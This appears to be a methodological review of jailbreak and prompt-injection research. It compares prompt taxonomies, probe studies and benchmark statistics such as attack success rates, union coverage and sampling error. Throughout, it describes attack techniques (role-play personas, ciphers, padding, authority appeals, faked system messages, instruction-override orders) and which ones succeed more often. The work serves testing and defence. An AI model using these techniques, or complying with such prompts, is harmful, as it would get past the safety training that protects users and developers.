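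To control for length, Pan and colleagues added meaningless tokens to the original prompts. This raised Qwen's ASR by at most one point and slightly lowered Llama 3's. But the padding only lengthened the prompts from about 137 tokens to 144, to match the rewritten prompts at 146. The control therefore rules out an effect of seven extra tokens but provides no evidence about prompts that are thousands of tokens long.

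### Whether different jailbreaks share a cause

If all jailbreak prompts worked in the same way, the differences between attributes would be superficial, and signs learned to predict success for some attack types should also predict it for the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 prompts made from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. To predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, they trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state after it has processed the prompt but before it answers.

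When the training data included every attack type, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three open-weight models and at least 70% on two others, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attack types out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted type was 74% to 79% for Ministral 8B, depending on the kind of probe, but only 41% to 64% for Gemma, Qwen2.5 and the two Llama models.

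Confounding may explain why the probes did so well on familiar attack types. Success rates varied widely between types. On Ministral, the median was 26% and the highest was above 90%. A probe could therefore score well by identifying the attack type and how often it works, without detecting anything that makes a prompt succeed. Such a probe would fail on types missing from its training data, as most of these did.

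The poor results on new types are evidence against a simple common cause, but they do not rule one out. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a shared feature their probes cannot detect. Their measure may also have been too strict. They trained the probes on equal numbers of successes and failures, but successes could be much rarer or more common in a new attack type. A probe might rank the new prompts correctly and still misclassify many of them because its cut-off was wrong.

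Their second experiment suggests that the attacks have something in common. They used the probes to adjust the models' internal states during 100 requests that contained no jailbreak. Average compliance was 21% without adjustment, and the most effective probe could raise it to 41% or reduce it to 5%, so what the probes learned from jailbreak prompts also affected refusal in general.

Chowdhury and colleagues found a possible stage that role-play attacks share. When their prompts succeeded, harmful and harmless requests still produced distinct internal states while the model was reading the request, but these states were much less distinct at the point where the answer begins. Prompts modeled on GUARD showed a similar pattern. Different attack types may all weaken this last step before refusal but reach it by different routes. That would fit both sets of results, but neither study tested this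 explanation across attack types.

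## How jailbreak prompts have been classified

If jailbreaks get past refusal in different ways, a tester has to sort them before deciding which to include. Some researchers sort prompts by content or by the mechanism that seems to make them work. Others sort them by origin. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, groups 17 attack methods partly by whether a person designed the prompt or an optimisation program found it.

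A classification of jailbreak prompts is of little use for testing unless different people would give a prompt the same label. It also needs room for attacks that were unknown when it was made, and its labels should help predict outcomes such as whether a model will comply.

### Categories drawn from collections of prompts

Researchers made early classifications by reading collections of jailbreak prompts and grouping them. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) started with eight patterns from a technical report. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, then merged some patterns, added others and sorted the prompts again until they agreed. They ended with ten patterns in three types: pretending, attention shifting and privilege escalation. One prompt could contain several patterns.

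Yu and colleagues drew the categories in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) from the prompts themselves. Three researchers independently read 448 prompts and proposed categories and narrower patterns, which became five categories and ten patterns. Disguised intent prompts give the request an innocent-looking purpose, such as research or a joke. Role-play prompts supply a persona or an imagined scene. Structured response prompts dictate the form of the answer, for example by asking for it in another language. Virtual AI simulation prompts tell the model to imitate another AI system. Hybrid strategies combine several approaches.

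Having three readers makes it less likely that a category reflects one person's habits. But the readers shaped the definitions themselves, so outsiders might apply the categories differently. Reaching consensus through discussion, as Liu and colleagues did, also hides how often the readers disagreed at first.

The hybrid category gives the same label to a persona combined with a translated answer and a joke combined with a simulated AI, so the label doesn't show which combination worked. Ciphers and the nonsense strings that search programs produce have no obvious place in any of the five categories. A classification based on one collection of prompts tends to miss types that the collection lacks.

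### Seven families and a test on a detector

Giarrusso and colleagues merged overlapping categories from earlier classifications and refined the result while studying the students' 1,364 conversations. The students had two-hour sessions and nine tasks between them, from eliciting biased statements to extracting a hidden word. Because a conversation could receive several labels, the counts in the table overlap.

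| Family | What the prompts do | Conversations | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Supply a role, a story or a harmless-looking setting | 696 | 15.1 |
| Goal conflict | Add aims that compete with refusing | 624 | 11.9 |
| Cognitive overload | Distract the model with complex tasks or long text | 289 | 13.1 |
| Persuasion | Argue for compliance or apply pressure | 250 | 14.4 |
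| Data poisoning | Plant misleading examples or premises in the conversation | 198 | 17.2 |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguise the wording | 139 | 9.4 |
| Privilege escalation | Claim special access | 100 | 11.0 |
| Automatic attacks (not a family) | Use a trigger that a program found earlier | 51 | 23.5 |
| No technique (not a family) | Ask directly | 110 | 6.4 |

The name "data poisoning" can mislead, because it usually refers to tampering with a model's training data. Here it refers only to the conversation.

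A prompt's family doesn't predict its success very well. Success rates ranged from 9.4% for the lowest family to 17.2% for the highest. If someone had chosen those two families in advance, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But it is the largest gap among 21 possible pairs, which makes chance a more plausible explanation. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Students succeeded 48% of the time at getting the model to break an arbitrary restriction, compared with 14% overall, so a family they used often on that task would look more effective than it was.

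The seven families account for 2,296 labels, or about 1.7 per conversation, which makes it possible to examine combinations. When students combined techniques, those who dictated the opening words of the model's answer succeeded 31.1% of the time. The most effective pair combined this technique with mixing legitimate and harmful aims, and succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). These results don't suggest that the second technique helped, but 20 conversations are too few to rule it out.

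Giarrusso and colleagues give no figure for agreement between annotators, but they did test whether the taxonomy helps a detector. They showed GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 conversations in which the attack had succeeded, and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. It gained 13 correct detections and lost two, a difference that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

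The taxonomy therefore changed what GPT-5 flagged, but this doesn't show that it made GPT-5 a better detector. The test included no harmless conversations, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The long list of jailbreak techniques may have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation, harmful or not. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy using the same set of conversations, so the test doesn't show whether it would help with new attacks.

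In a second test, GPT-5 had to name the techniques that were likely to make the model comply in its next answer. With the taxonomy, it found on average 26% of the families that the annotators had recorded, compared with 22% without it. For the narrower techniques one level down, the share rose from 14% to 20%. These figures may be low partly because GPT-5 had to name only techniques that were likely to work, while the annotators had labeled everything the students tried. Without a measure of human agreement, it is also unclear how high a detector could reasonably score.

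### The MLCommons taxonomy

MLCommons needed a classification to choose attacks for a benchmark, and in February it announced its taxonomy as groundwork, without scores for any model (MLCommons, 2026). Maple and colleagues drafted a hierarchy, then tried to place attacks from papers and practitioners' reports in it. They revised the hierarchy whenever an attack fit two categories or none.

The taxonomy has four branches, eight categories and 17 narrower types. Perturbation changes the wording of a request but keeps its meaning, such as by misspelling or paraphrasing it. Some of these edits are made for a single prompt, while others, such as tuned strings, can be reused. Encoding abuse covers codes, hidden characters and requests placed inside a data format such as JSON. Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules, or give it a role or template to follow. Composition and ordering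 concerns how the parts of a prompt fit together, as when harmless context leads up to a harmful request or the model has to assemble the request from fragments.

Maple and colleagues set six requirements for a taxonomy that is to serve as the basis of a benchmark.

| Requirement | Problem without it |
|---|---|
| Cover only single prompts to a finished model | Testers can't tell whether the prompt or something else, such as tampered training data, caused a failure |
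| Sort by mechanism first, not by type of harm | Attacks that need different defences end up together |
| Give each prompt exactly one category | The same prompt counts several times in the statistics |
| Use one rule for each division into subcategories | A new attack fits in several places |
| Base each category on prompts that testers can run | Categories remain too abstract to test |
| Cover the main kinds of attack | The test concentrates on familiar styles such as role-play |

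They also scored eight earlier classifications against these requirements, crediting none with more than three and their own with all six. Because they wrote the criteria and did the scoring themselves, the scores aren't independent evidence that their taxonomy is better. A classification that deliberately allows several labels fails the third requirement by definition.

The full marks they give their own taxonomy are open to question, because they list translation among the attacks the sixth requirement should cover, yet exclude multilingual and cross-lingual attacks from the taxonomy.

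#### One category per prompt

When a prompt uses several techniques, Maple and colleagues assign it to the category of its dominant mechanism. If no mechanism clearly dominates, they leave the prompt out and save such cases for later versions. To help annotators independently reach the same answer, they wrote cues for what belongs in each category and what doesn't.

In October, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reported a reliability of 0.88 among nine reviewers who judged whether 40 responses were unsafe. This figure does not measure agreement about which category a prompt belongs to.

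Maple and colleagues treated the taxonomy as complete once every attack they had collected fitted exactly one type. They had excluded prompts without a dominant mechanism, so the perfect fit is partly a result of the scope and is weak evidence that future attacks will fit. To accommodate new attacks, they can add types at the lowest level while keeping the meaning of the higher levels fixed, so that old results remain comparable. They add a new branch only if the same trick appears in more than one attack.

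#### What the taxonomy leaves out

Maple and colleagues exclude attacks on training, attacks through outside documents or tools, and attacks that unfold over several messages. They exclude multi-message attacks because each message depends on the earlier replies, which makes labeling and controlled comparison harder. They also exclude attacks that rely mainly on social engineering. Their examples of social engineering involve deceiving people, as in phishing, so a prompt that tries to persuade the model may still be in scope, though none of the eight categories is specifically for persuasion.

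These exclusions make a test easier to repeat, but they remove some of the conditions in which models failed unexpectedly, such as the four-message conversations of Pratap and colleagues and the Tamil translations in SORRY-Bench. A good score on a benchmark that follows the MLCommons taxonomy is no evidence that a model is safe in either condition.

#### Whether the categories predict success

Maple, Yucel and colleagues used the taxonomy to test eight open-weight models. Prompts in the role-play and template category produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and those that wrapped the request in a data format or similar structure did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding tricks, direct orders to drop the rules and both kinds of perturbation were between 12.0% and 14.9%, compared with 11.1% for plain requests.

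The category labels appear informative, but the four branches are much less so. Data-format wrappers belong to the same branch as encoding tricks, and role-play belongs to the same branch as direct orders. In both branches, the success rates of the two categories differ by at least 17 percentage points. A tester who reported only branch averages would hide most of the variation.

The evidence for the categories is also limited. The results cover only 11 attacks in seven categories, so a high rate may reflect one particular attack rather than the whole category. The eighth category has no results because the researchers dropped its only attack after finding a problem with the judge. The low rate for encoding may again mean that some models failed to read the prompts.

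### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Many classifications combine jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which untrusted text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. For example, an AI assistant asked only to summarize an email might obey an instruction contained in it. Maple and colleagues regard jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection that aims to get around safety rules.

In *PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue that jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap but neither category contains the other. They define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by how it works. Text that makes a customer-support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. If a model has no standing instructions, a role-play that extracts dangerous information from it is a jailbreak but not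 an injection, because there are no instructions to override.

Whether asking an assistant for its code word counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition. Damianakis and Psounis classify the request as an injection because only the developer's instruction keeps the word secret. It is also a jailbreak if that term includes breaking a developer's policy.

The distinction limits what their figures show about jailbreaks, because the figures exclude collections of harmful requests that have no instructions to override. Many techniques, including personas and ciphers, occur in both kinds of attack but may be more common in one than the other.

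### PIAtlas and several labels per prompt

To build PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the text could change to make a model obey it. They identified six parts of the text and made a class for each, then divided the classes into 34 techniques. Annotators label a prompt with every class that applies.

The table shows the percentage of attack templates in each class, both for 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks and for a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack a simulated email assistant.

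| Class | What changes | Example | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | An order to disregard earlier instructions | 99 | 99 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Text formatted like a system message | 35 | 76 |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is to a filter or reviewer | A cipher | 5 | 69 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim of authority | 29 | 67 |
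| Scenario framing | The situation | A persona or fictional world | 14 | 4 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A ban on refusing | 8 | 12 |

Disguised wording and faked sources were far more common in the competition submissions than in the benchmark templates. Competitors could adjust their attacks to the assistant's defences, so a benchmark with little obfuscation may poorly represent the attacks a defended system will face. But only about 2% of the distinct submissions succeeded, so the last column mostly shows failed attacks on one email assistant.

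Damianakis and Psounis separate the construction of a prompt from three other dimensions: how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants, and how someone found the text. Earlier classifications often mix them. Of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes, 779 matched at least one of the six classes, and 709 belonged to other dimensions. A category for data theft, for example, describes a goal that an attacker could pursue with a persona, a cipher or a plain command.

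#### Agreement on the labels

A language model assigned the labels and quoted the words that justified each one. The first author then labeled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the two sets of labels, measured by micro-F1, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 means an exact match.

A high class score is easier to get than it looks, because almost every template counts as instruction manipulation. Someone who gave every benchmark template only that label would score about 0.68, still much lower than the actual 0.97. However, the 0.97 is for agreement between a model and a person who helped design the scheme, so it does not show that two outsiders would agree.

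#### Room for new attacks

Damianakis and Psounis found that none of the 1,488 earlier categories required a seventh class, which they present as evidence, though not proof, that six are enough. They would add a class only for a new mechanism that recurs in at least three independent sources, does not fit as a technique within an existing class, and needs its own kind of defence. For example, they place gradual escalation over several messages under social engineering because each step builds on an earlier commitment.

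Annotators can label almost any new attack because a text that passes none of the other tests counts as instruction manipulation by default. If an attack worked in an entirely new way, it might get this label without anyone noticing that it needed a new category. Being able to label every attack is therefore weaker evidence of coverage than it seems.

Shvets (2026) also left room for new attacks. The classification draws on 932 security studies and has 507 categories at its lowest level, 106 of which come from reasoning about possible threats rather than from the data. Maple and colleagues, by contrast, require a real example for every type, which keeps the categories testable but means they can add a type only after someone has used the attack.

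Any coverage figure also depends on how its author classifies attacks. Shvets arranged attacks in a grid of four targets and six techniques, and found that HarmBench and two benchmarks for AI agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover at most 25% of it. Damianakis and Psounis found that AgentDojo alone uses four of the six classes in PIAtlas. The two figures are compatible because the grid includes threats such as disrupting a service, which PIAtlas treats as goals rather than classes.

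#### Whether the classes reflect more than wording

Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether a program could recover their labels from the text alone. The program grouped the benchmark templates using embeddings from a model they had instructed to represent a prompt's construction rather than its topic. It put two templates from the same benchmark in the same group 98% of the time when they used the same techniques, and 39% of the time when they used different ones.

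When two templates from different benchmarks used the same techniques, the program grouped them together only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. It seems to have relied heavily on the wording typical of each benchmark. A detector trained on one benchmark might therefore fail to recognise the same technique in another. The labels could still be correct, since a person can recognise a persona in two very different texts.

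These tests examine what attacks contain and do not measure how often each class succeeds. Damianakis and Psounis suggest that testers could search for weaknesses one class at a time, but they have not compared this with an unguided search.

### One prompt classified both ways

A tester might cast the assistant as a gatekeeper in a play, add about 3,000 tokens of unrelated stage directions, and write the request for the code word in a simple cipher at the end.

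Under the MLCommons rules, the prompt is in scope because it is a single message in one language. The annotator must then decide which mechanism dominates. The prompt belongs with role-play and templates if the persona dominates, and with encoding tricks if the cipher does. If neither clearly dominates, the prompt gets no category and is left out of the collection.

Under the PIAtlas rules, the annotator decodes the cipher and then checks the text for each class. The table shows the result, along with attributes that the tester could measure directly.

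| Part of the prompt | MLCommons, if the persona dominates | PIAtlas | Measured attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper persona | Role-play and templates | Scenario framing (persona) | Role-play: present |
| Stage directions | Not recorded | Obfuscation (overload) | Length: about 3,000 tokens |
| Cipher | Not recorded | Obfuscation (encoding) | Encoded text: one sentence |
| Request for the code word | Not recorded | Instruction manipulation (plain command) | Position: end of the prompt |

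If the prompt succeeds, a tester using the MLCommons label would attribute the success to role-play, although the cipher or the length may have caused it. PIAtlas preserves all three possibilities but doesn't record the prompt's length. Its overload label applies because unrelated text buries the request, and it might not apply to a prompt of the same length whose 3,000 tokens told a relevant story. Under either scheme, a tester who wants to study length therefore needs to measure it directly.

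### One label or several

When each prompt has a single label, it counts once, so the categories add up to the whole collection. Testers can then give every category the same weight and keep the mix constant from year to year. With several labels, a prompt that combines a persona and a cipher counts toward the success rates of both categories, so the two rates are no longer independent.

Annotators may also agree more easily on one label than on a whole set. If two people agree on each of six yes-or-no labels 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will give identical sets to only 74% of prompts. But a single label requires them to decide which technique dominates, so two annotators could notice the same features in the gatekeeper prompt and still choose different categories. Researchers would need to have the same people label the same prompts under both systems to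 find out which problem is worse.

Giving each prompt a single label discards more information in some collections than in others. Of the benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labeled, 38% had only one class and 77% had at most two. One of these classes is nearly always the instruction itself, so most templates have at most one class that distinguishes them from a plain command. In the other 23%, a single label would omit at least one distinguishing class. It would omit more in the competition sample, where templates averaged about 3.3 classes.

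Giving each prompt several labels is especially useful when the effect of one technique depends on another. In the tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, the effect of a persona depended on another technique in this way, which a tester who labeled all those prompts only as "role-play" could not have discovered.

Recording combinations of techniques doesn't separate the effects of techniques that always occur together, and it divides the data into small groups. The 4,663 benchmark templates had 631 sets of class and technique labels, an average of about seven templates per set, which is too few to estimate a success rate for most combinations.

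Testers can get most of the benefits of both single-label and multi-label classification by recording every technique in a prompt and marking one as dominant. They can then report single-label totals and recalculate them if the rule for dominance changes. If they record only the dominant technique, they have to reread every prompt to identify the others. Recording every technique takes little extra work when testers write the prompts themselves, as with the 20 rewrites in SORRY-Bench, because they already know which changes they made.

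## Why testing one attribute gives misleading estimates

An overall attack success rate (ASR) is an average over the kinds of prompt in the test. If each prompt has exactly one label, then

ASR = w₁·ASR₁ + w₂·ASR₂ + … + w_k·ASR_k,

where ASR_i is the rate for prompts with attribute i, and w_i is the share of prompts in the test that have it. The weights add up to 1, and whoever assembles the benchmark sets them by deciding how many prompts of each kind to include. A test of one attribute gives that attribute a weight of 1 and all others a weight of zero.

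Suppose model A gives harmful help on 2% of prompts that end in a nonsense suffix and on 40% of role-play prompts. For model B, the rates are 15% and 10%.

| Share of suffix prompts in the test | Model A: overall ASR | Model B: overall ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| 70% | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 12.5 |
| 0% | 40.0 | 10.0 |

Model A looks much safer when the test uses only suffixes, but model B looks safer once role-play makes up more than about 30% of the test. Both models are the same in every row.

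Giving every category equal weight makes the overall result depend on how the tester draws the categories. When role-play is one of two categories, it counts for half of the total. Splitting it into personas and fictional settings raises its share to two thirds. Weights that match real use would be easier to interpret, but testers rarely know what mix of prompts a model will receive.

### Changes in published scores and rankings

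In the October 2026 MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found an overall unsafe rate of 18.65%. The same models would have had an overall rate of 23% to 25% if half the prompts had been split equally between role-play and data-format wrappers, the two categories with rates above 32%, and the other half had come from the four categories with rates below 15%.

Changing the mix of test prompts can also make models appear safer. The benchmark's main figure is the "resilience gap", the rise in the unsafe rate when testers turn the seed requests into jailbreak prompts. The gap fell from 19.8 percentage points in the 2025 release to 7.57 points in the new one. Maple and colleagues warn against treating this drop as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

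Their category rates are also uncertain. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. With that false-alarm rate, it would report at least 37.9% unsafe responses even for a model that gave only safe ones. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower in the benchmark itself, and may have differed between categories.

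Some rankings of real models have reversed as in the invented example. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, ran 30 published attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and the same judge throughout. Attacks that generate many candidate prompts and keep the best succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4 and 50.9% on GPT-5.1. Attacks that revise the prompt in response to the model's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time on GPT-4 and 26.8% on GPT-5.1. The six-point gap for the first kind comes from five attacks, so a different selection might have removed it. The 45-point gap for the second kind is much less likely to be due to which attacks were selected.

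In the same tests, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average ASR, about 9%. Half of the attacks never succeeded on it, so a tester who picked one attack at random would have had a 50% chance of finding no weakness. Yet one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. Leaving out those two would have lowered the average to 5% and hidden the model's worst known weaknesses.

AI agents rebuilt these attacks from the published papers, and each attack kept its own number of attempts. Differences in success between attacks therefore partly reflect how many attempts each one made. This matters less when comparing two models under the same attacks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) also reports that adding jailbreaks to direct requests substantially changed safety rankings. Llama models that had looked robust failed at least several times as often, while the attack success rate for Claude models sometimes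 fell.

### Average exposure and the weakest point

A weighted average estimates how often a model fails on a particular mix of prompts, which helps a developer estimate how many harmful answers to expect from everyday use. A determined attacker, however, can abandon prompts that don't work and keep using the kind that does. For that attacker, the relevant failure rate is 40% for model A and 15% for model B, whatever the weights.

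The attacker can also try several kinds of prompt on the same request. If role-play breaks 30 of 100 requests and a cipher breaks 25, the two together break between 30 and 55. The total is 30 if role-play breaks every request that the cipher does, and 55 if they break none of the same requests. If their successes were independent, the expected total would be 47.5. The separate rates don't determine the total, so the tester has to record which requests each attribute broke.

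*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) takes a worst-case approach, counting "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse, and estimating the cost of finding one. On the two susceptible models, expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. A worst-case score therefore depends heavily on how well the testers search. If they find nothing, they know only the minimum cost to an attacker using the same method. Adaptive testing, in which testers use earlier responses to choose the next prompt, is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

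### Union coverage and the Variant Sensitivity Measure

A single attack method can also vary a great deal, because it may have many settings. Each combination of settings is a variant, and researchers often report only the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting two more figures. Union coverage is the share of requests for which at least one tested variant succeeds:

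UC = |S(v₁) ∪ S(v₂) ∪ … ∪ S(v_m)| / |P|,

where P is the set of requests and S(v) is the set that variant v breaks. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best variant is from the average one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

The VSM is zero if all variants do equally well, and close to 1 if one does much better than the rest.

#### Three PAIR templates

Maple and colleagues first tested PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests. They combined PAIR's three published templates with one, two or three rounds of revision, which made nine variants. They used HarmBench's classifier to judge the responses. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each template succeeded.

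| Template | Mistral-7B: one round | Mistral-7B: two rounds | Mistral-7B: three rounds | Qwen3-0.6B: three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19 | 42 | 53 | 61 |
| Logical appeal | 17 | 31 | 55 | 64 |
| Appeal to authority | 24 | 47 | 69 | 75 |
| Any of the three | 48 | 75 | 88 | 93 |

On Mistral-7B, the most effective template succeeded on 69 of the 100 requests, and at least one of the other templates succeeded on another 19. A developer who tested only the most effective template would have missed those 19, and one who tested only the role-play template would have missed 35 of the 88.

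The nine variants averaged 39.7% on Mistral-7B, so the VSM is (69 − 39.7)/69, or 0.425. On Qwen3-0.6B it is 0.312. Most of the variation among the variants comes from the number of rounds. When every template gets three rounds, the VSM is only 0.145 on Mistral-7B and 0.111 on Qwen3-0.6B. Extra rounds give an attack more chances to succeed, so the VSM over all nine variants is a fairly poor measure of how much the choice of template matters.

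#### Thirty-six variants of an encoding attack

Maple and colleagues also tested an encoding attack with two settings, each with six values. They ran all 36 combinations on the same 100 requests.

| Model | Best variant | Mean of 36 variants | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52 | 7.1 | 0.864 | 85 |
| Mistral-7B | 81 | 15.9 | 0.803 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 2.7 | 0.842 | 43 |

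Against Llama-3.1-8B, the 36 variants together succeeded on two and a half times as many requests as the best single variant, so testing only that variant makes the model look fairly resistant.

The VSM depends on which variants researchers include. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 variants never succeeded. If Maple and colleagues had left those out, union coverage would still have been 43%, but the VSM would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.52. Researchers can raise the VSM by adding variants that do not work, so VSMs from two studies are comparable only if the studies tested similar variants. The weakness of union coverage is that adding variants can raise it but never lower it.

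### Chance and real complementarity

Maple and colleagues conclude that the PAIR templates are complementary, meaning that different templates break different requests. But several templates together can break more requests than the best single template even when they are all identical, because repeated attempts alone break more requests.

The templates' successes overlapped slightly more than they would have by chance, probably because some requests are harder than others whatever the template. If each template's successes on Mistral-7B had fallen on requests at random, the three together would have succeeded on 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or 93%, of requests. They succeeded on 88%. The results were also below the chance figures for one round (48% against 49%) and two rounds (75% against 79%), as were all three results for Qwen3-0.6B.

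A better comparison would be with repeated runs of the best template, but Maple and colleagues ran each variant only once per request. One can estimate what repetition would have done with a model from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They give each request its own probability of success per attempt and assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected share of requests with at least one success in N attempts is then

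ASR(N) = 1 − [β(β+1)…(β+N−1)] / [(α+β)(α+β+1)…(α+β+N−1)].

The best template's success rate on Mistral-7B was 69%. If every request were equally hard, running that template three times would reach 1 − 0.31³, or 97%. If difficulty varied so much that many requests almost always succeeded or almost always failed (a beta distribution with α = 0.69 and β = 0.31), three runs would reach 84%. Switching templates reached 88%, which lies between these two figures, so the data cannot show whether switching works better than repeating the best template.

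The encoding results provide better evidence of complementarity. On Llama-3.1-8B, only two of the six values of one setting produced any successes. The six variants with the first value broke 16 requests, and the six with the second broke 31. These successes were concentrated on certain requests, since the same number spread at random would have covered about 30 and 49 requests. But only four requests were broken at both values, when chance would produce about five. If the same requests had been easy to break at both values, the overlap should have been larger. The two values therefore seem to break different requests, although the numbers are small.

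Judging errors can also inflate a union. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) points out that every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a failed attack for a success. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, about 30% of requests would have at least one false success after 36 variants. Such errors probably don't explain the 43% on Llama-3.1-8B, because the judge flagged none of the 2,400 responses to 24 of the variants, although those responses may have been easier to judge than the others.

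All three models are small and open-weight, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Maple and colleagues left out leading closed models because of the cost, and the gap between the best variant and the union may be quite different on those. They also varied only two methods and did not compare attributes such as role-play and translation. Different attributes may well complement each other more than three templates for the same method do, but the study did not test this.

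### Randomness across attempts

If a tester collects only one response to each prompt, some verdicts will be due to chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared verdicts based on one response with verdicts based on several, using models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the two agreed 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at a temperature of 1, a setting that makes a model's output more random. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), nearly one in five jailbreak prompts received both the lowest and the highest possible score across ten responses.

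Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the attack success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The rates did not fall when the judge's temperature was zero, so they attribute the drop to randomness in the judge.

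The attacks ranked in the same order under the stricter rule, so this kind of noise may not matter to a tester who only wants to rank them. The rates themselves are less reliable. For most combinations, changing the random seed moved the ASR by up to 20 points, and in one case by 50. The test set for this comparison had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the ASR by ten points.

A request can be counted as successful if any attempt succeeds (a union) or only if every attempt does (a strict consistency rule), and the two can give very different results. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 99.9% of the time, but all ten will succeed only 0.1% of the time. The union is more relevant to an attacker who needs a single answer and can recognise a good one.

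#### The number of attempts

Some attacks gain more from extra attempts than others. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack based on small random changes to the text did worse than a rival method with one attempt per request, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. In their model, the share of requests that remain unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large, and α differs between attacks. If two attacks have each broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts, the model predicts that after 1,000 attempts, an attack with α = 0.4 will have broken 84% and one with α = 0.1 will have broken 68%.

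Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna. A fictional-scene template succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one response per request, while a method that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. With a limit of five responses per request for both methods, the template succeeded on 66% and rewording on 16%. The new limit also reduced rewording from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

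Repetition alone can also account for much of a jailbreak's apparent success. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unchanged requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 50 times each and at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. In an earlier study with the same requests and about 50 attempts, most jailbreak methods had success rates below 60% on this model. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were innocuous, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they are still a good reason to repeat the plain request as often as the jailbreak before crediting an attribute with the result.

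### Sample size

Beyer and colleagues also criticise the small datasets in this field. Commonly used sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some studies have used as few as 40. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the estimated rate p is 0.5 and its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/150) = 0.041.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 42% to 58%. An exact method, which Beyer and colleagues use, gives 41.7% to 58.3%.

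Testing more attributes with the same number of prompts makes each estimate less precise. If the tester divides the 150 prompts equally among five attributes and half of the attacks succeed for each, every 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 68%. A tester would need about 290 requests per attribute to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 20% and 30%, though usually fewer if every attribute is tested with the same requests. A perfect score on a small set also leaves considerable doubt, because a model with a true failure rate of nearly 6% would still refuse all 50 requests in about one test out of twenty.

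Small samples also exaggerate the best result. Suppose 20 variants all have a true success rate of 20%, and a tester tries each on 50 requests. If the results are independent, the highest measured rate will average about 30%. The VSM would then be about a third, even though all the variants are equally effective. A tester can avoid this error by choosing the best variant on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another.

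A confidence interval covers only the error from sampling requests and assumes that the sample represents the prompts of interest. In the invented example, more suffix prompts would narrow the interval around model A's 2% without bringing the estimate closer to its 40% for role-play. Similarly, a large benchmark of plain requests full of triggering cues can measure refusal of that wording very precisely but still predict refusal of neutral wording poorly.

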